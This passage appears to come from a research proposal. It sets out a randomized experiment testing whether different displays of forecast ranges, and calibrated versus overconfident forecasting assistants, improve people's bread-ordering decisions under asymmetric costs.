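A trial could use the baker's problem, with real payments that depend on people's costs. The forecast would always be 100 loaves, but the 90% range would be 80 to 120 on some Saturdays and 60 to 140 on others. For half of the Saturdays, a missing loaf would cost three times as much as an unsold one, and for the other half the costs would be reversed. The best orders would be:

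| 90% range | Missing loaf costs three times as much | Unsold loaf costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 108 | 92 |
| 60 to 140 | 116 | 84 |

People's orders should move towards these four numbers if a way of presenting the range improves decisions, but towards 100 in every case if it only makes them trust the forecast more. Researchers who measured reliance by how close orders came to the point forecast would count a move towards 100 as a success, even though it would worsen the orders of anyone who had already allowed for the costs. Reversing the costs also prevents researchers from mistaking a general habit of baking more for skill.

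The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of six presentations:

1. the point forecast alone
2. a range with no percentage
3. a 90% range
4. a 50% range and a 90% range
5. twenty dots
6. the quantile that matches the costs, with the chance of running out

They would score each order by comparing its expected cost with that of the order an ideal user would place given the same information. Actual outcomes would be a poor measure. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out, a doctor who correctly judges melanoma to be the most likely diagnosis hasn't reasoned badly if the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

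People would rate their trust and confidence separately. In *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways to show Covid-19 forecasts and found that none was best for accuracy, trust, surprise and effort together. A single combined score would hide such differences.

Half of each group would have a calibrated assistant and half an overconfident one, whose stated ranges and recommendations were based on only 70% of the real uncertainty. Some people in each half would also see a record of 50 past forecasts. A useful record should lead people to widen their safety margins with the overconfident assistant but not with the calibrated one. If people trust both assistants more after seeing the record, it is only reassuring them.

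The group that sees the matching quantile could do well just by copying it. To test whether they are still using their own judgment, the researchers could sometimes tell people about a street festival that usually adds 30 sales and that the assistant doesn't know about. People who are using their own judgment will add about 30 loaves to the recommendation instead of copying it.

Participants should make the first 20 decisions without seeing the results, because most people who ask an assistant for a forecast don't learn the outcome straight away. Another 20 decisions with results would show how much practice helps. If people's average scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a guess, each group would need about 175 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between groups.
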